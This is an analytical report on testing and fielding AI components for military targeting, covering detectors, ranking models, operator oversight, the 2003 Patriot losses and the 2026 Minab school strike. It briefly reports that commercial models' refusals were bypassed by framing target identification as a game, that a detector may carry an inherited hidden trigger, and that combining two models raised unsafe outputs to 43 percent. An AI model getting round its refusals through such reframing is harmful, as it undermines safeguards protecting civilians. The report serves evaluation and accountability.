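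The ranking model takes reports as input, not observations of vehicles, so a range trial limited to drones and tanks would not test its vulnerability to false reports. The opposing force would also have to plant false information as a real enemy might, for example in social media posts or radio messages about a unit's location.

Operators affect the result in all three cases. A platoon would soon complain about an untuned model that sends its reports late, and would treat the adapted detector like any other detector. The ranking model is more worrying, because an officer gets a short list in confident prose and has little time to check it. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, each officer in a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September raised the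 same concern (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

This kind of haste can occur without generative AI. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, the best-known Israeli targeting programs of that war were not general-purpose models. Operators may defer to a ranked list whatever software produced it, so testers should also measure how operators use lists from narrow models.

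People do catch some errors. In an interview in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described how a language model translating intercepted Arabic confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list until someone noticed. This example doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed. Testers can estimate how many errors officers miss by planting known errors in the list and having officers review it at a wartime pace. If officers reject 30 of 40 planted errors with two minutes per target, but only 14 with 20 seconds, human approval provides much less protection at the faster pace.

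Measures of time saved can't replace such a test. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that new software, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that faster work isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Do outcome tests make the design irrelevant?

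One side of the dispute holds that a sound operational test catches any bad component, whatever its design, and that a military can't be misusing a model that passes. Testers count the tanks the component finds and the ambulances it leaves alone. Nobody can explain a narrow detector's weights either, so requiring an explanation would exclude narrow detectors along with chat models. On this view, if an unusual model protects the bridge better than anything else, keeping it off the drone because of how it works would get soldiers killed.

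Critics of generative AI concede part of this argument. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the Pentagon could easily have exposed the risks by applying proper military standards in its pilot projects with general-purpose models. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, judged early use of generative models in weapons unlikely because they fell short of what militaries usually demand of critical weapon software. Both arguments depend on the tests working when they are run.

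Khlaaf's main objections are that general benchmarks have displaced tests of the actual job, and that errors pass from one model to the next when several are chained together. She told Democracy Now! that the baseline accuracy of such systems is 30 to 60 percent but gave no source, so the figure is weak evidence. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that there are no formal methods for evaluating how reliable generative AI is, and that trials can't cover every situation a weapon might meet. He thinks the technology will probably enter weapons slowly, but he doesn't rule out that some states will field it early for prestige, for military advantage or because of commercial pressure. He cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, since it launched satellites that it knew often failed.

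Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue from the law of war that states should have to prove before deployment that the model, its interface, the operators and the pace of operations together allow lawful decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules and guarantees.

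The untuned model is mostly evidence for trusting outcome tests. A range trial would reveal its slowness, refusals and false reports, and if its recall is as low as 50 percent, it will fail even the 16-vehicle test. The claim that passing rules out misuse is weaker. Someone can get the untuned model to mark a man with a rifle just by editing the prompt, which isn't possible with a narrow detector trained on three types of vehicle. Passing a test on armoured vehicles near a bridge is no evidence that the model can tell a fighter from a farmer. The result should therefore apply only to the prompt, targets and conditions in the test.

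The adapted detector supports that side even more strongly. Boulanin's point about missing formal methods applies to the detector, but he acknowledges that it applies to any weapon that relies on machine learning for critical functions, so it is a reason for caution with all learned detectors rather than for treating this one as a special case. The exception is that the detector may have inherited a trigger from its base model, and an outcome test can't reveal a trigger that no tester knows to include.

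The critics have the stronger argument about the ranking model. The US military already uses such models, as it did with Claude in the 2026 Iran war. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn court statement that a version of xAI's Grok inside Maven "enabled" forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley made the statement to show how much the military depends on the model, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's computers. The statement is good evidence of heavy use, but it contains no error rate.

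Combat use may not provide the missing evidence either. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, quotes a US military spokesperson as saying there is "no way of knowing" whether AI played a part in particular strikes. If the military can't tell which strikes involved the software, it can't work out how often the software was wrong.

The most recent public test results for Maven partly support both sides. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. The evaluations exposed a weak component, as defenders of outcome tests would predict. The military still used Maven in the Iran war, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the software had improved by then. The comparison also leaves out speed, which is the main reason to use software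 that is less accurate than a person.

The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone runs the test and acts on the result than about whether a generative model can be tested at all. The evidence would support a halt on ranking models that no one has tested at a realistic pace. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on any AI system behind a targeting decision, which could also stop a narrow detector that had passed a demanding operational test. Doubts about generative models don't apply to such a detector, so stopping it would have to be justified by broader legal or moral objections to AI in targeting.

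### What vendors' use rules add

Some companies restrict how customers may use their models, but those limits do little to stop a determined military buyer. Euronews reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic after the company refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and signed one with OpenAI hours later. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology. War on the Rocks accepts that leaving such policy decisions to companies has its own problems, but warns that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose the vendors with the fewest limits while it lacks the capacity to check their products.

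Companies also change their own rules. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* states that Meta and Google quietly removed long-standing commitments not to use AI in weapons or surveillance.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would allow all three cases as long as a person approves each target. This is why Shoker and Dorsey call such red lines a low bar that diverts attention from the targeting software the companies already supply.

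Refusals built into a model are not dependable either. Terrill reports that almost all the commercial models in the Vals AI study identified targets once the researchers said the task was for a game. A small change of wording can therefore alter the untuned model's recall. Testers should use the exact prompt and model version that the troops will have, since a government version may refuse less often than the public one.

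The rules are still useful as a warning. If a company says its model isn't reliable enough for a certain use, the buyer should ask why before paying for a trial. The company may have commercial or legal reasons to exaggerate the model's abilities or limits, so the buyer also needs to check its claims. SIPRI (2026) concludes that states' legal and policy commitments require them to ask whether and why they need a military AI capability, and to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. Asking why the drone needs a general-purpose model could reveal a poor choice that range trials would not.

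### The three cases at each gate

The table assumes that testers carry out every check, including those that no rule requires for the component.

| Gate | A: untuned model | B: adapted detector | C: ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the rules | Outside the AI manual, but the drone still gets an operational test | Arguable | Outside the AI manual, and may get no operational test |
| Model documentation | Shows that nobody has measured vehicle recall | Covers the military training but says little about the base model | Describes the model but not each new use of it |
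| Access to training data | New video rules out copies, but gaps in the training data stay hidden | Testers see the vehicle images but not the base model's data | The base data stay hidden, and nobody has an agreed key for rankings |
| Speed on the weapon's hardware | Shows long delays | Shows whether it keeps up with video | Tells testers little, because it runs on servers |
| Accuracy | Shows low recall and many false reports, but can miss rare conditions | The same as for a narrow detector | Shows lost targets only if testers score the whole list |
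| Repeatability | Shows random answers if testers repeat the images | Little to find | Shows unstable rankings if testers shuffle and rerun the list |
| Opposing force | Shows the effect of nets and decoys, and of written words if opponents try them | Shows the effect of nets and decoys but not a hidden trigger | Shows nothing unless opponents plant false reports |
| Operators | Shows late or confusing reports | The same as for a narrow detector | Shows misplaced trust if testers plant errors and keep a wartime pace |

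## Why a component that passed can still fail in combat

A test result describes one version of a drone, on certain days, against an opposing force supplied by the drone's own army. To predict from it how the drone will perform in a war, testers have to argue that the test was enough like the war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for trusting a fielded system into claims about what the system must do, evidence from tests, and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that the drone finds 95 percent of the armoured vehicles approaching a bridge, and the evidence might be that it found 59 out of 59 on a range. The argument would be that the vehicles, weather and soldiers on the range were typical of those at the bridge. If they were not, the programme has little reason to expect the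 drone to work there, even with excellent test results and complete paperwork.

### The eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and found eight assumptions behind the 240 existing test practices they extracted. They asked whether these assumptions hold for AI agents in command and control, the work of directing military forces. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and often using software tools and memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a project of this kind, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

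| Assumption | What testers take for granted | Simplest component for which it fails, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Fixed detector |
| Specifiable inputs | They know when they design the test what inputs the system will receive | Agent |
| Fixed integration surface | They know before fielding which platforms, databases and tools the system will connect to | Agent |
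| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials in the same conditions are independent samples of a stable process | General-purpose model |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | Fixed detector |
| Stable objective | The system pursues the same goal in the test and in use | Agent |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Fixed detector |
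| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Fixed detector |

The last column is inferred from how each component works. Richard and colleagues leave out classical machine learning and generative models that answer once and keep no memory, so they don't sort the assumptions this way.

Four of the assumptions are doubtful even for a narrow vehicle detector with frozen weights. The detector has a fixed list of possible answers, but nobody can sort images into groups that it is certain to treat alike, so testers can't be sure that results from a sample apply to the rest. Test evidence also becomes outdated when the enemy changes its camouflage, even if the weights stay the same. Composability fails when the detector works badly with other components, and supervisability fails when its operator can't see its mistakes.

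A general-purpose model with a fixed prompt may give different answers to the same image. Testers can manage this by running each image several times, as long as the model has no memory and its weights don't change. The model's answers also don't come from a fixed list, which further weakens the first assumption.

The other three assumptions fail only when a system starts making choices that testers used to make. An agent that maintains a map of nearby ships, for example, may decide which radars and aircraft to query. Testers who change the weather can't easily tell whether the weather or the sensors changed the result if the agent responds by querying different sensors. Agents can also gain new tools after approval and reorder their own priorities. A commander who sees a new priority can't tell from the output whether the agent responded to fresh intelligence or misread the orders. The language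 model that ranks targets becomes such an agent if its software lets it choose which databases to search.

Richard and colleagues did not test any system. They infer most of these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and they acknowledge that secret programmes may already have solved some of them. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose through personal contacts. They did not assess how to restore supervisability, which they call the largest gap, because that requires research on human operators that their documents didn't cover.

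Their answer to the problem is to make narrower claims. "The drone finds armoured vehicles" is too broad for any test to support. A programme might be able to support the claim that this version, with this camera, finds at least 95 percent of uncovered armoured vehicles over open fields in daylight. For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest three more kinds of claim that testers could support:

- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, such as a correct target that the agent found by misreading a report.
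- Software checks dangerous actions against fixed rules and blocks those that break them.
- The differences between repeated runs stay within a measured range.

Even these narrow claims depend on methods that are still immature. The claims also leave more work for the commander, who has to notice when the drone is operating outside the conditions they cover.

### Good components that combine badly

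Suppose a wrong target has to get past two checks before anyone fires: software that flags doubtful reports, and an analyst who reads the file. In separate tests, each catches 90 percent of planted errors. Out of 1,000 wrong targets, the software should let 100 through and the analyst should catch 90 of those, which leaves ten. But this assumes that the errors the software misses are no harder than average for the analyst. In general,

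P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(analyst misses, given that the software missed)

If the software and the analyst rely on the same outdated database, the analyst might let through 80 of the 100 remaining wrong targets. That is eight times as many as expected from the separate tests, although neither component has become worse.

Testers can find out whether the software and the analyst miss the same errors by running the two checks in sequence and scoring the analyst only on errors the software missed. This takes many more planted errors than testing either check alone, because only about 20 of every 200 will reach the analyst. The planted errors also need realistic causes. If testers plant only typing mistakes, the two checks may seem to fail independently, even though both would miss an error caused by an old photograph.

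Richard and colleagues describe other ways that sound components can fail together. Three agents, planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance respectively, might each produce a valid plan but assume different positions and timings for the same troops. An error can also seem more credible as one agent after another repeats it. The standard remedy is fault injection, in which testers insert a known error at one hand-over and follow it through the system. For the drone, they could make the detector label an ambulance as an armoured carrier and record whether the tracker, the ranking software or the operator corrects it.

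The best numerical evidence Richard and colleagues cite comes from an experiment with chat models. Attackers got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse, so its figures don't apply to targeting, but it shows that component results can fail to predict the result for the combination. Testing the whole system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Richard and colleagues also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A handful of full-system trials could easily miss an effect of that size.

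### Operators who cannot act as the check

Operators may not catch a model's mistakes, even when a programme relies on them to do so. In the automation studies that Richard and colleagues review, more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it leaves people less aware of what is happening and worse at taking over when the automation fails. In remote supervision, the time available to intervene is consistently one of the best predictors of success, and it often matters more than experience.

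Explanations from the software don't reliably help, since they sometimes make people trust it too much. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that users of military automation have trusted it both too much and too little, depending on how the system presented its advice and what feedback it gave.

Approval records are poor evidence that operators are checking anything. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong. An operator who rejects exactly the wrong ones and an operator who rejects one in 100 at random both approve 99 percent of recommendations, but the second lets through 99 percent of the errors. Testers need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell the two operators apart.

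Testers can plant known errors to see whether operators catch them, but the number they plant affects the result. If one recommendation in ten is wrong during a two-hour trial, operators soon learn to be suspicious. In the field the rate might be one in 1,000. At one recommendation a minute, an operator would wait nearly 17 hours on average between errors, and people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. A trial full of errors can therefore make operators look better at catching them than they will be in service.

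If testers planted errors at the realistic rate, they would need 59,000 recommendations, or nearly 1,000 hours of watching, to see how operators handle 59 errors. A faster approach is to run some shifts with many errors and some with few, and compare the share that operators catch. If they catch 80 percent when errors are common and 50 percent when errors are rare, the programme should not count on 80 percent in combat, where the share may be below 50 percent.

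### Conditions the test never represented

The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, which requires a prototype to work in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They base this on known weaknesses of AI models rather than a new experiment. Their point also applies to operational tests, since a successful week on a range covers only that week's conditions.

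A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let c be the share of field encounters that happen in conditions like those tested, and r the model's recall in those conditions. If nothing is known about the other conditions, recall in the field could be anywhere in this range:

cr ≤ field recall ≤ cr + (1 − c)

If a component has a recall of 97 percent in the tested conditions, and 80 percent of encounters in the field occur in those conditions, its field recall could be anywhere from 77.6 to 97.6 percent, depending on its recall in the untested conditions. More trials in the same conditions would make the 97 percent estimate more precise, but the range would still be 20 percentage points wide. To guarantee a field recall of 95 percent without assuming anything about untested conditions, the test would have to represent at least 98 percent of encounters.

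The lower limit is pessimistic, because a detector will usually find some vehicles in unfamiliar conditions. But c, the share of encounters that the test represents, is only an estimate, and the enemy can change the true share. If armoured columns keep getting through in smoke, more of them will travel in smoke, and a test that represented 80 percent of encounters at the start of the war may represent 50 percent a month later. Testers should therefore state how they estimated c and run some trials in the conditions that an enemy could most easily create.

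### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one American and one British jet, killing three airmen. Fox News reports that in a third incident a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Patriot classified targets using criteria that people had programmed, so the case is evidence about how a whole weapon can fail but provides little evidence about learned models.

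The British inquiry gives the clearest account of one of these losses. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles on 22 March when its system began tracking a Royal Air Force Tornado. The screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the crew. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

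A minister's statement in Hansard (2004) gives the misidentification as the immediate cause but says no single cause was to blame. The contributing causes included the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria covered missiles from around the world, and the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in the identification equipment, which the aircrew apparently thought was working. It also reports that the battery was operating on its own because of its communications equipment. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists other factors, including crew training, firing doctrine and the routing of aircraft.

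Separate tests of the components could have missed this fault. Broad criteria would do well in a trial against anti-radiation missiles, because they catch almost anything that resembles one. Measuring the false-positive rate would require a trial with friendly aircraft. The crew could also have passed a test of whether it followed the rules, because it did follow them. But it was a weak check on the classification, because it relied on the same screen and on identification equipment that had failed.

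A trial of the whole system could have tested all eight combinations of three conditions: identification equipment on or off, the Patriot battery connected to other units or operating alone, and the friendly aircraft flying towards the battery or past it. The Tornado was shot down under one of these combinations. Testers could have used a simulator to feed tracks to real Patriot equipment and repeated each combination many times with a trained crew.

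Testers would have had to choose the dangerous combination of conditions deliberately, because a trial of ordinary flights would probably have missed it. Suppose each ordinary friendly flight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misidentified. A trial with 500 flights would have a 95 percent chance of showing no misidentifications, but 20,000 flights in a war would produce two on average.

In January 2005 a Defense Science Board task force (2005) issued a summary of its inquiry into the Patriot's performance. According to Fox News, the task force called the Patriot a "substantial success" overall, with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles apparently shot down. But SpaceNews reports that it also found that the systems had too much autonomy, combat identification had performed poorly, and the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The task force wanted troops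 to play a greater part in choosing targets. The British case suggests that this would help only if the troops also had better information, because another person looking at the same symbol could easily have made the same decision.

The Patriot lacked a proper fix for a known fault as well as adequate testing. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force's view that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise", and its puzzlement that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly. Another test would have done little about the fault unless it had also led someone to repair it or restrict the weapon's use.

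### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, though counts vary. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House rejected the mission's work.

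The Pentagon has not published its explanation. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, unnamed sources said that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections. Officially, the investigation was continuing. On 22 November the causes were still undisclosed, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which drew on The Atlantic. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

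#### Old intelligence

The accounts agree most closely about the intelligence. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported in March that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Free Press Journal, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

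The New York Times reportedly found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That would date the images to about 2019, but commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by about 2017 and a football pitch and painted play areas in 2018. The officials' images may have been older than reported, a problem that newer images would solve. It is also possible that the school was visible in them to someone who knew what to look for, which would call for better analysis.

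#### Reliance on software

The claims about software are less certain. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, combined radar, imagery and communications data into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which units should strike which targets and with what weapons. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faults in that data, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

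CNN's sources blamed people more directly. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three of them said the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the platform flagged old files but couldn't detect that their contents were wrong. Staff might then have ignored the only warning they had while expecting the software to flag errors in the contents.

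There is no public evidence that an AI model chose the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* states that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack it. The Decoder repeats the claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. Even if Claude did suggest that many targets, this doesn't show that Minab was among them or that a suggestion from Claude led to the strike.

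Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. His sources said reviewers could have had computer vision software compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested this. A perception component might therefore have helped prevent the strike. Albergotti also claims that AI would be unlikely to make this error, which is doubtful because one chat model in the Vals AI study repeatedly marked the same school as a military target.

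#### Which tests could have revealed the fault

Ordinary weapon and perception tests would probably not have helped. According to the reporting, old data led to the choice of coordinates, and nothing in it suggests that the missiles strayed. A detector that correctly outlined every building in the picture would have passed its test. Software with a rule against striking schools would have checked the database and found the site listed as a military facility. Useful tests would have covered the data and the people using the software.

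| Reported fault | Test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the main database | Enter a correction in the separate system and see whether it appears in the target file |
| The site's listing was out of date | Compare a random sample of listed sites with new images |
| Staff expected Maven to notice contradictions | Plant contradictory records and see whether the software or the staff catch them |
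| Officials ignored warnings about old intelligence | Count how many warnings lead to a recheck at wartime pace |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Run the exercise with the specialists who will be available in the war |

Some of these tests would take little effort. The first test in the table would need one analyst and one record. If one in 100 listed sites had become civilian, a random check of 300 sites would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The check might well not include Minab, but finding any such site would show that the database needed correcting before anyone used it to plan strikes.

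Tests of staff need to run at a realistic pace, because an exercise with slow reviews would be a poor guide to a campaign with fast ones. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, staff work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven. Suppose a careful review takes three hours per target and a quick one takes five minutes. Reviewing 1,000 targets carefully would take 3,000 staff hours, while reviewing them quickly would take about 83.

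Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the software may have missed others. To estimate how many it misses, testers could give Maven a set of sites whose use is known to have changed, including some where the only evidence is in a separate system, and count how many it flags.

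## Fielding decisions, updates and retesting

Officials have to decide whether to field a weapon even though its tests can't rule out every failure in combat. Suppose that, according to the summary of the drone's test report, the component found 116 of 120 armoured vehicles, a recall of 96.7 percent against a pass mark of 95 percent. An official who reads only the summary would probably approve the drone, but details later in the report could change that decision.

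### Reading the test report

The official first needs to know what the testers tested and which version. If the 120 vehicles appeared only in recorded video, the figure covers only the model, not the drone, its operators or its weapon. If the testers flew version 3.1 and the factory now ships version 3.3, the report covers a version that no platoon will receive. A careful report identifies the weights by a digital fingerprint and lists the score threshold, camera, processor and tracker, because a change to any of these can change the result.

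Suppose 100 of the vehicles drove past in daylight and 20 at dusk, and the component missed one in daylight and three at dusk. Its recall at dusk was 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Its overall recall is high mainly because most of the trials took place in daylight.

The test hasn't demonstrated a recall of 95 percent, even though the component scored higher than that. By Wilson's formula, the 95 percent confidence interval for 116 out of 120 runs from about 92 to 99 percent. The interval for dusk runs from 64 to 95 percent. Both intervals should be wider if the vehicles came in a few columns, because vehicles on the same flight aren't independent trials.

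Omissions are harder to spot. The official should compare the list of trials with the operating envelope and ask about any gaps, such as no trials with smoke or decoys. The report might also state that the component marked no ambulances as targets. If the testers had only eight ambulances, the true error rate could still be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### What should block, restrict or permit fielding

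The Department of Defense's AI manual tells testers what to evaluate but doesn't list the findings that should stop a component from reaching troops. For the drone, a programme could reasonably adopt these rules before the test:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The component marks ambulances more often than the limit allows | Block |
| Operators can't recognise dangerous behaviour in time to stop it | Block |
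| The factory ships a different version, and nobody has compared the two | Block until testers compare them |
| Recall is good in daylight but poor at dusk | Restrict to daylight |
| Nobody has flown the drone in snow | Restrict to places and seasons without snow |
| Results are good, but there were too few trials to demonstrate the pass mark | Restrict to a few units and continue testing |
| An adequate test demonstrates every pass mark, and the programme can monitor the drone and undo updates | Permit for the tested version, targets and conditions |

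Restrictions work only if troops understand and can follow them. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that troops will be responsible for deciding when to deploy AI-enabled systems, so they need to know the systems' limits. But a platoon under attack at dusk may use the drone even if its handbook forbids it. A more dependable restriction is software that hides the model's detection boxes in poor light and leaves the operator with plain video.

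The test office has no veto, so the milestone decision authority, the official who decides on production, makes the choice. For some programmes this is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and for many others a senior acquisition official in the service. Once any required test is complete, that official can approve the drone despite a poor report.

An official may have good reasons to field a system despite a poor test report. A drone that misses a fifth of the armoured vehicles may still help a platoon that otherwise has only binoculars, as long as the soldiers keep searching by eye. That reasoning doesn't justify fielding a drone that marks ambulances as targets, because the platoon might never have attacked them without the drone. An official who overrides a poor report should put in writing which fault the department is accepting, which units will use the drone and when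 the permission expires.

### Monitoring for drift

The drone's test results become less reliable as conditions change. The enemy may switch to new nets, snow may cover the fields, or dust may scratch the camera lens. The AI manual requires a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that could call for more testing. It also directs test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift".

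Software can look for drift without knowing which of the model's answers are right. One method sorts the model's confidence scores into bands and compares the share of scores in each band during the test, p, with the share in the field, q. The population stability index adds up the differences:

index = Σ (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose 20 percent of the scores were low, 30 percent medium and 50 percent high during the test, but the shares in the field are 35, 35 and 30 percent. The index is then about 0.19. Banks use this index to monitor credit-scoring models, and by a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a serious change.

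The index shows that something has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. It may rise because there is more farm traffic on the road. It may also barely move while recall falls sharply, because a vehicle the model misses completely gets no box and therefore no score.

To measure recall, testers have to know where the vehicles were. Analysts could label a random sample of field video, but if one object in 200 is an armoured vehicle, they would have to label about 11,800 objects to find 59 of them. It's easier for a unit to drive its own armoured vehicles, fitted with copies of the enemy's latest camouflage, past the drone.

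Suppose the unit makes 20 such passes a week and raises an alarm if the component misses three or more. If the passes are independent, a component with 95 percent recall sets off a false alarm in about 8 percent of weeks. If recall falls to 80 percent, the alarm goes off in 79 percent of weeks, so two weeks of checks would catch the drop about 96 percent of the time. Repeated passes by the same few vehicles would be weaker evidence.

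### The GAO review of October 2026

The Pentagon doesn't always know whether anyone will do this monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the congressional auditors at GAO published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the department applies its "responsible AI" policy. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected uses. These included automatic target recognition, the same kind of job the drone does.

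Three of the ten officials who answered said they "don't know" whether their projects will be continuously monitored after deployment, KJZZ reports. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, six principles that encourage monitoring. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, which may be a good sign because it shows the teams looked for risks.

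The three "don't know" answers are a warning, but they don't show how common the problem is. They don't mean "no", and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO also didn't choose the ten uses at random, so the 30 percent figure can't be applied to all 378. Even with a random sample of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 60 percent. Still, an early stage is a weak excuse for a project covered by the AI manual, which requires the test strategy to include the monitoring plan.

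The tenets carry less authority than the manual. Czyz told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. Because the manual excludes generative models, the only provision for monitoring them may be the tenets, which merely encourage it.

The department also has few people to follow this up. Most posts were empty in February at the Responsible AI Division, whose duties, according to GAO, include building trust through testing and monitoring. Military Times reports that 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible AI efforts were incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI. The department agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but according to KJZZ it had done neither by 22 October.

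### Checking an update

Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model on new images. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another, so testers run a regression test, in which the old and new versions both process a fixed set of images with known answers. The set should include examples of every serious fault testers have found and of objects the weapon must never attack.

When testers run each version of a model on the same images, any difference in the results comes from the new version and not from an easier test. But a fixed set can't show how the model handles camouflage newer than the images. Developers who study the failures may also fix the model's errors on those images without improving it more generally. Testers therefore also need to run an independent test set that keeps growing.

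Suppose an update raises the drone's average recall from 0.95 to 0.96, but raises its false-positive rate on ambulances from 1 percent to 4 percent. On the road from the earlier example, where 100 of the 20,000 objects are armoured vehicles and another 100 are ambulances, the results would be:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles found, out of 100 | 95 | 96 |
| Ambulances wrongly reported, out of 100 | 1 | 4 |
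| Other objects wrongly reported, out of 19,800 | 397 | 397 |
| Recall | 95% | 96% |
| Overall false-positive rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Precision | 19.3% | 19.3% |

The new version looks slightly better on average, with higher recall and a rise in precision from 19.27 to 19.32 percent. A programme that checks only these figures would approve the update. But for every extra armoured vehicle the new version finds, it marks three more ambulances as targets. If the ambulances are built on the same hull as the enemy's armoured carriers and operators approve half of those reports, the platoon will fire on four in every 200 ambulances instead of one. A separate limit of 1 percent for ambulances would stop the update.

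That limit is useful only if the regression set contains enough ambulances. With 50 ambulances, the new version has a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes and a 40 percent chance of making at most one. With 300, the testers could reject any version that marks more than six of them. If the ambulances are independent trials, the new version would then pass only about 4 percent of the time, and the old version would fail about 3 percent of the time.

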